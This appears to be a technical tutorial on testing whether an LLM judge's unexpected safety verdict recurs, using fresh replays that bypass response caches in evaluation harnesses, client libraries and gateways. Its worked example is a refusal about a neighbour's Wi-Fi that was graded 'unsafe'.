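# Testing whether an AI judge's verdict is reproducible by replaying it without caches

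## What an anomalous verdict is and what a replay tests

Developers of language models produce far more test outputs than people can read, so they often have another language model, called an LLM judge, grader or autograder, do the grading. The judge receives an output and instructions for grading it, and returns a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", a numerical score, or a choice between two outputs. Because the judge is a language model, it can give different verdicts on the same input. When it returns a verdict that nobody expected, the people who rely on it need to know whether it would return that verdict again. The direct test is a replay, in which someone sends the judge exactly the same input several more times, makes sure that it computes every answer anew, and counts how often the unexpected verdict comes back.

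The grading instructions usually take the form of a rubric. NAAIMES, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, defines a rubric in its best-practice guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as a set of scoring levels with explicit criteria for each. Some rubrics are long, while others are just lists of yes/no questions. Shergadwala's *The Stability Trap* (2026) uses such a list in a design for auditing human-resources software, where the judge returns a short justification and an answer for each question. The safety judge in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) returns a single word, SAFE or HARMFUL, which software converts to a 0 or a 1.

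That software, the harness, sends test items to the model or application under test (the evaluated system), stores the outputs, passes them to the judge and records the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word "transcript" for what the harness stores, the complete record of one attempt at a task. The same model may serve as both judge and evaluated system, but the two roles are separate, and an error in one can look like an error in the other.

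The result can affect whether a model is released and how analysts spend their time. Ayyagari (2026) notes in *Pinned and Still Unstable* that developers justify many releases of leading models partly by their places on leaderboards scored by a judge. OpenAI has used LLM graders on GPT-5's answers to check a metric called "not_unsafe", which is close to the example below. For a later model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that the model must pass before it can be used internally. If such an evaluation relies on a judge's verdicts, one strange verdict can delay a release, and a team that dismisses it without checking may release something it should have held back. Russell (2026) reports in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, false alarms came to dominate the judges' flags and drew analysts away from real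 failures. The company's remedies included running the judge several times and failing an output only if every run failed it.

### One refusal marked "unsafe"

Suppose a team runs a safety evaluation in which users ask for help with harmful things and the evaluated system should refuse. In one test, the user asks for help getting into a neighbour's Wi-Fi network. The system politely refuses, suggests talking to the neighbour, and adds that owners of old routers should stop using WEP, an outdated form of encryption, because intruders can break it. The grader has passed hundreds of polite refusals, but it marks this one "unsafe".

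This verdict is anomalous, meaning it is surprising enough to need an explanation before anyone acts on it. It may still be correct, because the remark about WEP tells the user something about how networks fail, and rubrics differ on what counts as help. The judge in *When Do Model Internals Help?* counts partial assistance as harmful if the user could act on it, even with disclaimers. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a test of refusals in English and Somali, still labels a response "refused" if it adds only safety context too general to act on. A careful human grader could hesitate over the WEP sentence under either rule.

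The verdict has at least five possible explanations, three of which concern how often the judge returns "unsafe" for this transcript. The judge may do so practically every time, which makes the verdict a repeatable anomaly. It may return "safe" practically every time and have produced "unsafe" once by chance, which makes the verdict a sampling artifact. Or the transcript may be a borderline item, for which the judge returns "unsafe" on, say, four calls in ten and "safe" on the other six.

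The remaining two explanations do not concern the judge's present behaviour. A response cache, which returns an earlier answer instead of calling the model again, may have supplied an old verdict, perhaps one given under a rubric the team has since rewritten. Or the harness may have a fault. It may have cut the transcript short, so that the judge received the request for help but not the refusal. Length limits are common. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, a second judge, which checks for needless refusals, receives at most the first 600 characters of the prompt and 1,000 of the response. The harness may also have misread the judge's reply. For example, a program that searches for the word "unsafe" will find it in "there is nothing unsafe here".

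Some misreadings in published work are harder to notice. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) used a judge to sort refusals into kinds and counted the judge's empty replies as "other", which was also a label the judge could choose. A reader of the final table could not have told which "other" entries were empty replies. Rigid scoring rules can cause similar errors without a judge. Anthropic reports that a benchmark penalised the answer "96.12" because the scoring expected "96.124991…".

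### What each explanation predicts

A fresh judge instance is a call to the judge that carries over no conversation, memory or verdict from earlier calls. If the team replays the Wi-Fi transcript through a series of fresh instances and bypasses the response cache, the explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Verdicts in fresh replays | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable anomaly | "Unsafe" every time, or nearly | The judge received the whole transcript, and its own reply contains the verdict |
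| Sampling artifact | "Safe" every time, or nearly | The original log shows a complete input and a genuine "unsafe" reply |
| Borderline item | A mixture of both | Justifications often turn on the same disputed sentence |
| Old answer from a response cache | Whatever the judge returns today | With the cache switched back on, the old reply returns word for word |
| Constant harness fault | "Unsafe" every time, if the replay passes through the same fault | The log shows a cut input, or a reply that contradicts the recorded verdict |
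| Intermittent harness fault | "Safe" on most calls, with stray failures | The original log shows an empty or broken reply |

The counts alone do not distinguish all six rows. Ten "unsafe" verdicts in ten replays are equally consistent with a repeatable anomaly and a truncated transcript. If the transcript was truncated, the judge may be behaving sensibly, because each replay gives it a harmful request with no refusal attached. A replay repeats the input the judge received, so it preserves the truncation. Sending the full transcript is worth doing too, but it is a separate experiment because it tests a different input.

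A live cache does more harm because it can make a verdict look reproducible when it hasn't been retested. If ten replays return the same cached answer, the team still has only one sample from the judge. The judge also had to generate that answer originally, so tracing a verdict to the cache explains how it reached the log today but not why the judge first gave it.

Intermittent faults are harder to catch. The technology news site The Decoder lists several in *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, its article on an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI: empty or truncated responses, rate limits, and parameters passed incorrectly to the model. Epoch was looking at calls to evaluated systems, but calls to a judge use the same kind of connection and are probably vulnerable too. Such a fault can occur once and never reappear in a replay, just like a sampling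 artifact. Evaluators can tell the two apart only by checking the original log, which is one reason NAAIMES advises them to keep the judge's logs as well as those of the evaluated system, along with the model version, provider, code version and settings.

### The recurrence rate

What the replays estimate is a probability. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, treats a single call to a judge as a random draw: the question, the outputs, the grading prompt and the judge's settings stay fixed, and the verdict varies according to some distribution. The recurrence rate, written *p*, is the part of that distribution that matters here:

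*p* = P(a fresh replay returns the anomalous verdict | the same input, judge and settings)

For the Wi-Fi transcript, *p* is the probability that one more fresh call returns "unsafe". It is near 1 for a repeatable anomaly, near 0 for a sampling artifact, and well away from both for a borderline item. If *k* of *n* replays return "unsafe", the natural estimate of *p* is *k*/*n*, with a margin of error that depends heavily on *n*.

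The recurrence rate *p* is specific to one input, one judge and one group of settings. A judge can be very consistent on average and still give different verdicts on this transcript, so a measure of its general consistency can't replace *p*. The flip rate, which is the share of repeated verdicts on one item that differ from the most common one, can't replace it either. Suppose two transcripts are each replayed twenty times, and the judge calls the first "unsafe" nineteen times and the second "unsafe" once. Both have a flip rate of 5%, but their estimated recurrence rates are 95% and 5%, and the team would treat them in opposite ways.

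Replays that yield no verdict should be counted separately. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that, on a Portuguese-language benchmark, its judge declined to score certain safety items whatever the response contained. The original report averaged over the remaining items and did not mention the gap. The same omission would distort *p*. If ten replays of the Wi-Fi transcript give six "unsafe" verdicts and four refusals to grade, dropping the refusals raises the "unsafe" rate from 60% to 100%. The record should include all three counts: six "unsafe", none "safe", and four without a verdict.

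The original verdict alone is weak evidence about *p*. A judge with *p* = 1 was certain to return "unsafe" on that call, and a judge with *p* = 0.5 had an even chance of doing so, so seeing "unsafe" once favours *p* = 1 over *p* = 0.5 by only two to one. It strictly rules out only *p* = 0.

The Wi-Fi transcript got attention because its verdict was odd, and this selection further weakens the evidence from its verdict. Suppose an evaluation has 2,000 polite refusals. On 1,999 of them the grader has a 1-in-500 chance of returning "unsafe", and on the last one it returns "unsafe" every time. A single pass will produce about five "unsafe" marks on average, and about four of them will be sampling artifacts. All five look the same in the results file. Five fresh replays of each would usually distinguish the consistent verdict from the artifacts, because an item with a 1-in-500 rate has only about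 a 1% chance of returning even one "unsafe" in five calls.

For the same reason, the count should exclude the original verdict. The team started replaying because of that verdict, so including it pushes the estimate upwards. If three replays all return "safe", the original verdict recurred in 0 out of 3. Counting the original as well makes this 1 out of 4, an apparent recurrence rate of 25% for a verdict that never recurred.

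### Three meanings of reproducibility

According to NAAIMES, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility as well as validity. But evaluators use "reproducible" to mean several different things, so a team that claims its "unsafe" verdict is reproducible should specify what it repeated.

In the narrowest sense of a replay, the team repeats only the judging, with new judge instances grading the unchanged stored transcript. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) did this by sending the judge a byte-identical input eight times for each completed agent run. Ayyagari likewise generated every candidate answer once and then called the judge repeatedly. Since nothing about the evaluated system changes, any change in the verdict must come from the judge or the machinery that serves it. The recurrence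 rate describes only this kind of repetition.

A team can also ask the evaluated system for a new output. Anthropic recommends several trials of this kind per task, since a system that succeeds on one attempt may fail on the next. But then both the system's output and the grader's verdict can vary. If asked about the neighbour's Wi-Fi again, the system might refuse without mentioning WEP, and the grader might pass the new transcript. That would show that the system does not always write the disputed sentence, but not whether the grader would mark the original, disputed transcript "unsafe" again.

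In the widest sense, another team repeats the whole evaluation with its own harness and its own access to the models. It may draw new outputs and run a later version of the judge. Agreement under those conditions is stronger support for the evaluation's overall conclusion, but disagreement is hard to trace because so much has changed. A second team that finds no "unsafe" refusals may have used a better rubric, tested a different version of the evaluated system, or never drawn a transcript containing the WEP sentence. In its call for comments on a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST wrote that consistent practices for reproducible AI evaluation were only beginning to emerge.

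## Fixing the input and starting a new judge each time

To replay the Wi-Fi verdict, the team needs the exact request that the judge received. The prompt template in the team's code is not enough, because the harness filled it with a transcript, may have added the date or a worked example, and attached settings such as the temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its next token). If the team rebuilds the request from the template, it may test a different input without noticing.

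### The procedure

1. Recover the complete request from the log and read it. If the harness cut the transcript short, this is the cheapest moment to find out.
2. Compute a hash of the request, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes.
3. Save the request as a read-only file, and choose the number of replays, *n*, before the first call.
4. Send the request *n* times, each time to a fresh judge instance, with the response cache bypassed.
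5. Sort each reply into one of a fixed list of outcomes.
6. Tabulate the outcomes, leaving out the original verdict.

In pseudocode:

```
request = read_from_log("wifi-transcript")     # the body as sent
frozen  = sha256(request without seed)
n       = 10                                   # chosen in advance
tally   = {unsafe: 0, safe: 0, refusal: 0,
           timeout: 0, cut_off: 0, unparseable: 0}

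repeat n times:
    judge   = new_instance(conversation=empty, memory=off, workspace=empty)
    copy    = request with a new seed          # or with no seed
    stop if sha256(copy without seed) != frozen
    reply   = judge.send(copy, response_cache=off, automatic_retries=0)
    outcome = classify(reply)
    tally[outcome] += 1
    save(copy, reply, outcome)

report tally
```

The team fixes *n* in advance because people who stop when the count looks right tend to get the count they expected. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, ban this practice in their audit of LLM judges, and they also ban dropping replays that disagree.

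SHA-256, the hash function in the pseudocode, turns a text of any length into 64 characters. Zhu and Zhang used it to confirm that 100 judging requests, replayed at least 24 hours after the originals, matched their frozen plan exactly. They log two hashes per request. The "wire" hash covers the bytes in the order the software sends them. The "canonical" hash covers the same content with the named fields sorted alphabetically, so it ignores differences in field order. If the canonical hashes match and the wire hashes differ, only the layout has changed. A layout change can still matter. Zhu and Zhang threw out 160 calibration candidates after finding a fault in the field order.

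A hash is useful only if it covers the request as sent. In one of Zhu and Zhang's runs, the code had a setting to turn off the model's extended reasoning, but the setting never reached the request body. The judge kept reasoning until it hit the output limit, and 100 calls produced no usable ranking. The archived hash could not reveal the fault because it covered the arguments passed to the provider's client library.

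### What has to stay the same

| Part of the input | How it can change unnoticed | How to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The harness applies a new length limit or asks the evaluated system for a new answer | Send the stored text |
| Rubric | A colleague edits the shared file between runs | Use the wording in the logged request |
| System message | The template inserts today's date or a retrieved document | Send the logged text, old date included |
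| Candidate order | The harness shuffles the answers before each comparison | Keep the logged order |
| Model version | An alias starts pointing to a newer model | Request a dated version and log the name that comes back |
| Sampling settings | A library update changes a default | State every setting explicitly |
| Output limit | A lower limit cuts the reply off before the verdict | Keep the original limit |
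| Tool results | A live search returns a different page | Play back the recorded results |

The replay keeps any flaws in the original input, such as a wrong date in the system message or a truncated transcript. It also keeps the order of two answers, even though a judge may prefer whichever comes first. Swapping them is a useful test of that preference, but it belongs in a separate experiment.

Some harnesses rebuild part of the prompt for every call. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a judge prompt that includes a randomly chosen example from the same category and its score. If the harness draws a new example each time, ten replays may use ten different prompts. Retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, causes the same problem. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) found that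 the facts of retrieved cases and their recorded outcomes shift a model's decisions in opposite directions. If the harness adds each new verdict to its store of past cases, the next call may retrieve the "unsafe" verdict being tested.

A setting can also have no effect even though it stays the same in the code. When Zhu and Zhang probed several providers, one ignored a documented limit on output length and returned 39 times as much text as the limit allowed. Another rejected temperature 0 and accepted only 0.6. Such faults are hard to see in the replies. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of how judges respond to rewording, describes a discarded pilot in which a misconfigured sampling setting made a judge disagree with itself so often that the noise hid the whole effect under study, and nothing in the output revealed the error. A few trial calls per setting are a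 better check than the provider's documentation.

Judges with tools need more work because they make several requests per verdict. The team can freeze the first request, but the later ones depend on what the judge wrote in between. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary between runs, recommends snapshots, recorded tool outputs or simulated tools. A recording works only if the judge makes the same tool requests again. If the original judge looked up "WEP encryption" and a replay looks up "router security law", there is no recorded result to return. A snapshot of the searchable documents handles new searches better than a list of old answers. Without a snapshot, the team should record such replays as a separate outcome rather than silently let them search the live web.

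### What has to be new

Everything that could carry an earlier judgement into the next one has to start empty. For a simple judge, this means a new conversation containing only the frozen request. Some products also keep a memory across conversations, and the team has to switch that memory off. A judge that runs as an agent, with files and tools, needs a clean workspace too, because an earlier instance may have left notes or a results file there.

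Agent software can also add variation. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran one judge both inside an agent harness and through direct calls to the provider, and its repeated verdicts matched less often inside the harness. If the original verdict came from a harness, the team should replay it there, because direct calls would test a different setup.

Carry-over makes one verdict look like many. Suppose the Wi-Fi transcript is a borderline item with *p* = 0.4. Ten independent replays would all return "unsafe" with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500, so that result would be strong evidence against *p* = 0.4. But if the team asks for all ten verdicts in one conversation and the judge simply repeats its first answer, the probability of ten "unsafe" verdicts is 0.4, the same as for one, so the ten verdicts provide no more evidence than one.

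Real judges copy less completely than that, but earlier answers do influence them. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, gave 12 models yes/no judgements about code, forum comments and meals. Each item appeared either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. In the skewed conditions, 90% of the earlier answers were the same. The history moved the probability of "no" by about five percentage points on average, towards the prevailing answer. The shift was about twice as large for items on which the model was already uncertain as for the others, and five earlier turns had as much effect as fifty. A shared conversation therefore disturbs borderline transcripts most. Temkit's histories contained verdicts on *other* items. Ten requests to judge the same transcript would probably have a stronger effect, though the experiment did not test this.

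*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that case. Eight judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, sometimes after a short note giving an attempt number and a "prior score" drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven judges gave lower scores when the note was present, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points.

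The finding most relevant to replays comes from the researchers' closer look at GPT-4.1 on one creative-writing text. Without the note, the probability that the judge would open its score with a "5" was 93%. With the note, it was practically zero, and the probability of a "4" was practically 100%, so replays with the note attached would have looked very reproducible. The researchers picked this text because the note had a strong effect on it, so it is not typical. But it shows that a judge shown an old score can become *more* consistent while settling on a result it would seldom give without seeing that score.

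Telling a judge to ignore the old verdict is an unreliable fix. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a warning on two tasks. The shift remained in a scoring task, but the warning removed the average loss of accuracy in a task of labelling marketing messages. Without the warning, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of another model's mistaken labels when it could not see them and 11.3% when it could. Leaving the old verdict out of the input takes no extra effort and makes a warning unnecessary.

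### Judges that grade several items at once

To save money, many teams put several transcripts into one prompt and ask for a list of verdicts. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) measured how this affects individual decisions. Five open-weight models graded the same 2,000 items per task in random batches of 25. Reshuffling the items into new batches changed 11–22% of decisions about harmful comments and students' short answers. Renaming the item labels or rewording the instruction changed at most 8%. The models were small, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, but four larger ones, with up to 32 billion, still changed 6–15% of their decisions. On star ratings for reviews, an easier task, the small models changed only 3–4%.

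The researchers also edited the judge's context just before it wrote a verdict. Replacing its earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions, and replacing the neighbouring texts changed 9–26%. So pasting the Wi-Fi transcript into one prompt ten times does not give ten fresh judgements, because each later copy comes after the earlier copies and the verdicts on them.

Replay is harder when the original verdict came from a batch. In Xie and Alanwar's data, the model gave one student answer "correct" with 97% probability when grading it alone, and "partial" with nearly 100% probability in one particular batch. A team that investigates the "partial" verdict by replaying the answer alone will see "correct" nearly every time and conclude that "partial" was a sampling artifact, although the judge would return it on almost any replay of the original batch. A faithful replay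 sends the whole batch, from the beginning, to a new judge. Grading the answer alone is a separate experiment, and comparing the two results shows whether the other answers in the batch caused the verdict. Grading the answer in many batches does not replace grading it alone, because the majority verdict from fifteen random batches still differed from the single-item verdict on 8–18% of decisions.

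The same caution applies to judges that check one output against several criteria in a single call. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that combining criteria lowered agreement between repeated calls in seven of eight settings. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), GLM-5.1's overall result on coding tasks was 35 points lower with five rubric items per call than with one. If the original call combined criteria, the replay should therefore combine them too. For new evaluations, Xie and Alanwar recommend giving each ambiguous item its own prompt.

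### Why a fixed seed defeats the count

When a model samples its next word, the software draws on a stream of pseudo-random numbers, and the seed is the number that starts the stream. Hydari and Iqbal express the consequence in two lines. Before anyone fixes the random state, the output *Y* is a draw from a distribution:

*Y* ~ *D*(*P*)

Here *P* stands for the model's token probabilities and *D* for the procedure that picks tokens from them. Once the random state *R* is fixed as well, along with the model, the input and the numerical details of the computation, the output is a function:

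*Y* = *D*(*P*, *R*)

If the seed works perfectly, the judge returns the same verdict on every replay with that seed. So if the probability *p* of an "unsafe" verdict is 0.4, twenty replays with one seed return "unsafe" either twenty times (with probability 0.4) or not at all (with probability 0.6). Twenty independent draws would return it eight times on average.

Hosted services seldom apply a seed this strictly. Zhu and Zhang sent a fixed seed at temperature 0, and only 78 of their 100 replays reproduced the original ranking of ten candidates exactly. A ranking of ten changes more easily than a one-word verdict, so the figure does not apply to "safe" and "unsafe". But it shows that replays with a fixed seed can be neither identical nor independent, which makes them difficult to interpret.

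To estimate *p*, the team should send a different seed with each replay and log it, or send none. Removing the seed from the team's own code may not be enough, since harnesses often set one by default. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), for example, used seed 42 for all its experiments. Some services reject the seed field, as Mistral's did for Zhu and Zhang. Because the seed has to vary, the pseudocode leaves it out of the hash. The temperature stays at its original setting, even if that is 0, where the model always takes the most probable token and the seed has no effect.

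A fixed seed is useful for debugging. If the parser crashed on one reply, resending the request with the logged seed may reproduce that reply. A fixed seed also helps the team check that a change to its own software hasn't altered the judge's output. It is less helpful for comparing two rubrics, because a new rubric changes the token probabilities, so the same random numbers may select different words. The team should leave all fixed-seed runs out of the count. If the production system always uses one seed, replaying with that seed shows what the system will do again, but estimating *p* still requires varied seeds.

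### Replies that contain no verdict

A replay can end without a verdict because the judge refuses to grade, the connection times out, the reply stops before the verdict, or the parser fails to find one. These failures need different remedies, so each should have its own row in the table instead of being combined into a single count. Bellibatlu and colleagues record refusals flagged by the provider separately from replies their parser could not read. *Inside the Unfair Judge* reports that, for every judge it tested, more than half of the failures were replies that ended before the score or gave the score in words. It excluded failures from its comparisons, which was reasonable for average scores when fewer than 3% of replies failed, but the failure rate for a single transcript can be far higher than the average.

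Suppose the judge leans towards "unsafe" on half its calls for the Wi-Fi transcript, but writes longer justifications when it does. The output limit cuts off half of those replies before the verdict. Twenty replays would then give, on average, five "unsafe", ten "safe" and five without a verdict. What the team sees depends on the harness:

| What the harness does with a failed reply | Recorded "unsafe" | Recorded "safe" | Apparent rate |
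|---|---|---|---|
| Records it as a failure | 5 | 10 | 25%, with 5 failures visible |
| Drops it | 5 | 10 | 33% of 15 |
| Retries until it gets a verdict | about 7 | about 13 | 33% |
| Enters "safe" by default | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| Enters "unsafe" by default | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Silent retries are the hardest to detect, because the table shows twenty clean verdicts but not the roughly 27 calls the harness made to get them. Recording failures also lets the team bound the rate of "unsafe" verdicts, which would be 50% if every missing verdict had been "unsafe" and 25% if none had been. Raising the output limit would probably recover the missing verdicts, but that changes the input.

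Retries that depend on the verdict distort the results more. Suppose the judge returns "unsafe" with probability *p* = 0.4, and the harness asks again after every "unsafe" and keeps the second answer. It then records "unsafe" only when the judge returns it twice in a row, which happens 16% of the time.

A default score can even produce an anomaly that repeats on every replay. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, the judge always declined to score certain safety items, and the provider returned a refusal code for them. If a harness converts that code to "unsafe", twenty replays of such an item will give "unsafe" twenty times, though the judge never gave a verdict. Format errors can be just as consistent. One of Zhu and Zhang's requests to DeepSeek returned a bare list instead of the required labelled object in all ten rounds of testing.

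Zhu and Zhang count every invalid reply as a failure and never retry it. For a judge on their own hardware, pairs of replays agreed 98.7% of the time among well-formed rankings, but 92.8% when malformed rankings counted as disagreement. Temkit excluded the 7% of replies that the parser could not read, then recalculated the main effect under the worst assumptions about them. The standardised effect was 0.17 as measured, but could have been anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.32. An extra call may be justified only after a timeout, since the judge may never have received the request. The timeout should still stay in the table, because judges that reason for longer on difficult items also time out more often.

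### The record of each replay

Most of the fields below come from the log Zhu and Zhang kept for every call. The seed, the cache setting and the parser version are additions for this kind of test.

| Field | What the team can check with it |
|---|---|
| Item, run and replay number | That each replay appears once |
| Full request body, with canonical and wire hashes | That the input did not change |
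| Seed, or a note that none was sent | That the draws were separate |
| Model name requested and model name returned | Whether an alias moved |
| Provider's system fingerprint, even if empty | Whether the provider reported a different configuration |
| Time before and after the call, in UTC | Whether failures cluster, and how long the judge took |
| Response-cache setting | That the judge was asked to compute a new answer |
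| HTTP status, finish reason and token counts | Whether the call failed, the judge refused or the limit cut it off |
| Number of retries | Whether the harness discarded earlier replies |
| Raw reply, unmodified, with its own hash | What the judge actually wrote |
| Parsed outcome and parser version | How the reply became a row in the table |

Two of these studies needed something like the replay number. Zhu and Zhang had to discard a day's testing after two copies of their program wrote to the same folder and one round of 100 requests became 285. Temkit removed 2,186 duplicate rows that a similar fault had produced.

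The raw reply is worth keeping even when the parser seems to work. Temkit's original parser recognised "no" more readily than "yes". Temkit corrected the parser and ran it on all the stored replies, and the effect estimated from the data collected up to then rose from 0.14 to 0.17.

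## Caches that return old verdicts, and how to bypass them

The log records the response-cache setting because a cache can return an old reply without sending the request to the judge. There may be caches in the harness, in the library that sends the requests, and in any service between the team and the provider. Each cache computes a key from parts of the request. If the key matches that of an earlier request, called a hit, the cache returns the old reply. On a miss, the request goes on to the judge and the cache saves the new reply, usually with an expiry time.

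Suppose the grader has only a 2% chance of returning "unsafe" for the Wi-Fi transcript, so the original verdict was a sampling artifact. Five fresh replays would all return "safe" about 90% of the time. But if a live cache still holds the original reply, all five will return "unsafe". The five apparent agreements are copies of one observation, which the team had already excluded from the count.

If the original reply has expired from the cache, the judge generates a new verdict for the first replay, and the cache returns that verdict for the other four. The team then has one new observation instead of five, as it would if the judge had repeated its first answer within a single conversation.

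In a spot check for *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a judge called Luna made each of 82 judgements twice, the second time with the response cache bypassed. The two passes agreed on 71, but they could have agreed on all 82 if the second pass had reused cached responses.

Occasional cache hits are harder to notice than a cache that answers every repeated call. Ayyagari did not bypass caches when measuring how often judges changed their verdicts. Even the steadiest judge varied by 0.13%, so a cache cannot have answered every repeated call. It could still have answered some, which would have made the judges look steadier than they were, so Ayyagari treats the measured rates as lower bounds.

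A cache can also hide a change in the judge. Suppose the provider updates the judge, and the new version passes the Wi-Fi transcript every time. A cache that still holds the old reply will keep returning "unsafe", and the team will spend time explaining a verdict that the current judge no longer gives. The reverse is worse for safety, because an old "safe" can hide the fact that the current judge would fail the transcript.

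### What harnesses store

Promptfoo, an open-source harness, caches successful replies from model providers by default. The replies stay on disk for 14 days, according to Promptfoo's *Caching*. The cache key combines the provider, the request, the provider's settings and, where applicable, the variables that fill the prompt. A team that replays the Wi-Fi transcript the next day without changing any of these will probably get the previous day's verdict.

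Repeats work differently. With `--repeat 5`, promptfoo gives each repeat its own section of the cache, so the first run can produce five separate replies. Running the same evaluation again can return those five replies from the store. Suppose the first run gives two "unsafe" and three "safe". The second run then gives two and three as well, in the same order, and a team that adds them up will report four "unsafe" in ten, apparently stable from one day to the next. It has still made only five draws. Raising the setting to `--repeat 10` would presumably mix five old replies with five new ones. For fresh calls every time, Promptfoo recommends combining two options:

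```
promptfoo eval --repeat 5 --no-cache
```

Promptfoo's *Command line* specifies that with `--no-cache`, promptfoo neither reads the disk cache nor writes to it. The old reply therefore stays in the cache, and the team can turn the cache back on after the test to check whether the anomalous verdict came from there. Running `promptfoo cache clear` also forces new calls, but it deletes the old reply needed for that check.

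Promptfoo does not cache errors or empty replies. This is sensible for most uses, but a cached rerun then retries only the failed calls and reuses every existing verdict. After a few reruns, the failures may no longer appear in the table, much as happens with silent retries.

Inspect AI, a harness from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), caches replies only if the user turns caching on. According to UK AISI's *Caching*, stored replies expire after one week by default, and the cache key is made from the model's name and address, the messages, the generation settings, the tools and the number of the epoch, which is Inspect's term for one repeat. Because each epoch has its own key, five epochs get five separate replies on the first run, but a rerun within the week can return the same five. With `per_epoch=False`, the epochs share a stored reply, so five repeats can produce only one observation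 even on the first run.

UK AISI also warns that the cache key contains the model name as the team wrote it, so if an alias like "gpt-5.5" starts pointing to a newer version, the cache can still return the old version's verdicts. Cache settings can also fail. A recent list of fixes from UK AISI includes a bug that made some entries expire after one week, even though they were set never to expire.

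Other harnesses use their caches under different conditions. DeepEval's command-line tool ignores cached results when the user asks for repeats, which is the safest arrangement for a replay. According to lmms-eval's *Response Cache*, that harness stores only replies it treats as deterministic, such as those at temperature 0. If the judge runs at a higher temperature, every repeat is a new call. At temperature 0, the cache would hide any remaining variation, such as the changed rankings in Zhu and Zhang's replays.

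Within each model's folder, an older cache in lmms-eval identifies a reply only by its task name and document number. If someone rewrites the rubric but keeps the task name, the cache could therefore return a verdict given under the old rubric. This was one possible explanation for the Wi-Fi verdict.

LangChain's *Experiment configuration* describes LangSmith's repetitions, which rerun the evaluated system and the graders, and its disk cache, which reuses the results of identical API calls. LangChain does not specify what happens when both are on, so the team should leave the cache off or test the combination.

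LangSmith's repetitions and the `trial_count` setting in Braintrust's *How to deal with nondeterminism* also rerun the evaluated system along with the judge. If every cache is off, this can replace the stored transcript with a new one, so the judge no longer grades the original. To avoid this, developers can load existing outputs from a file in Promptfoo or set caching for individual model calls in Inspect.

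Harnesses may also save finished scores so that a crashed run can resume where it stopped. At Airbnb, a job that fails at example 8,000 resumes from stored scores, according to *From weeks to a day* (Saberidokht, 2026). The cache key combines the sample, the evaluated system's output, the judge's configuration and the metric. Reusing a saved score sends no request, so a network log won't show it. It can also leave one results file with verdicts from two different days, and possibly from two versions of the judge.

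### Client libraries and gateways

A judge call usually passes through a client library, the code that turns a function call into a request to the provider. DSPy, a library for building programs out of model calls, caches replies in memory and on disk by default. It looks up each reply by a key made from all the request's arguments except credentials. A developer can replace this key, and DSPy's tutorial shows one that contains only the messages. When the tutorial uses that key to send the same question to two models in turn, the second call returns the first model's answer. A team that compared two judges using such a key could find perfect agreement because both sets of verdicts came from the first judge.

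Some organisations also send their requests through a gateway, a service that sits between their software and several model providers. One person may configure it for everyone, so the team running the replay may not know that the gateway has a cache.

OpenRouter's *Response Caching* describes an optional cache that keeps replies for five minutes by default and 24 hours at most. The cache returns stored replies word for word, whatever the temperature. A preset (a saved group of settings) can turn it on without the request showing it. If the team then sends five replays one after another in quick succession, only the first reaches the judge, and the other four get its stored reply. Replays sent at the same moment can all miss the cache, because OpenRouter does not combine simultaneous requests.

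Cloudflare's gateway leaves caching off by default. When caching is on, the cache key covers the full request, the provider, endpoint, model and credentials. Cloudflare's *Caching* also describes a custom key that replaces these. If someone uses "safety-judge" as the custom key for a whole evaluation, the gateway will return the first transcript's verdict for every later one until the entry expires.

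A cache can return a mixture of verdicts even when the judge did not answer each time. Helicone's *Intelligent LLM response caching to reduce costs and improve latency* describes "bucketed responses for variety", in which the gateway keeps several replies to the same request. If it holds three replies for the Wi-Fi transcript, twenty replays served from the cache can return a plausible mixture of "safe" and "unsafe" drawn from at most three of the judge's answers.

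### Caches that match similar prompts

The caches above require an exact match on their keys. A semantic cache also accepts a prompt that is similar to an earlier one. It converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns the stored reply if the cosine similarity between the new prompt's embedding and the earlier one's exceeds a threshold. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

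This is a poor fit for judging, where a single sentence can decide the verdict. Let *k* be the stored request to grade the Wi-Fi transcript, *q*⁺ a new request that deserves the same verdict, and *q*⁻ one that deserves a different verdict. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) states the difficulty as a condition on the embeddings *E*:

cos(*E*(*k*), *E*(*q*⁻)) ≥ cos(*E*(*k*), *E*(*q*⁺))

When this holds, every threshold that accepts *q*⁺ also accepts *q*⁻. It could easily hold here. If *q*⁻ is the same transcript without the WEP sentence, it is nearly identical to *k*, while *q*⁺ might be a similar refusal in quite different words.

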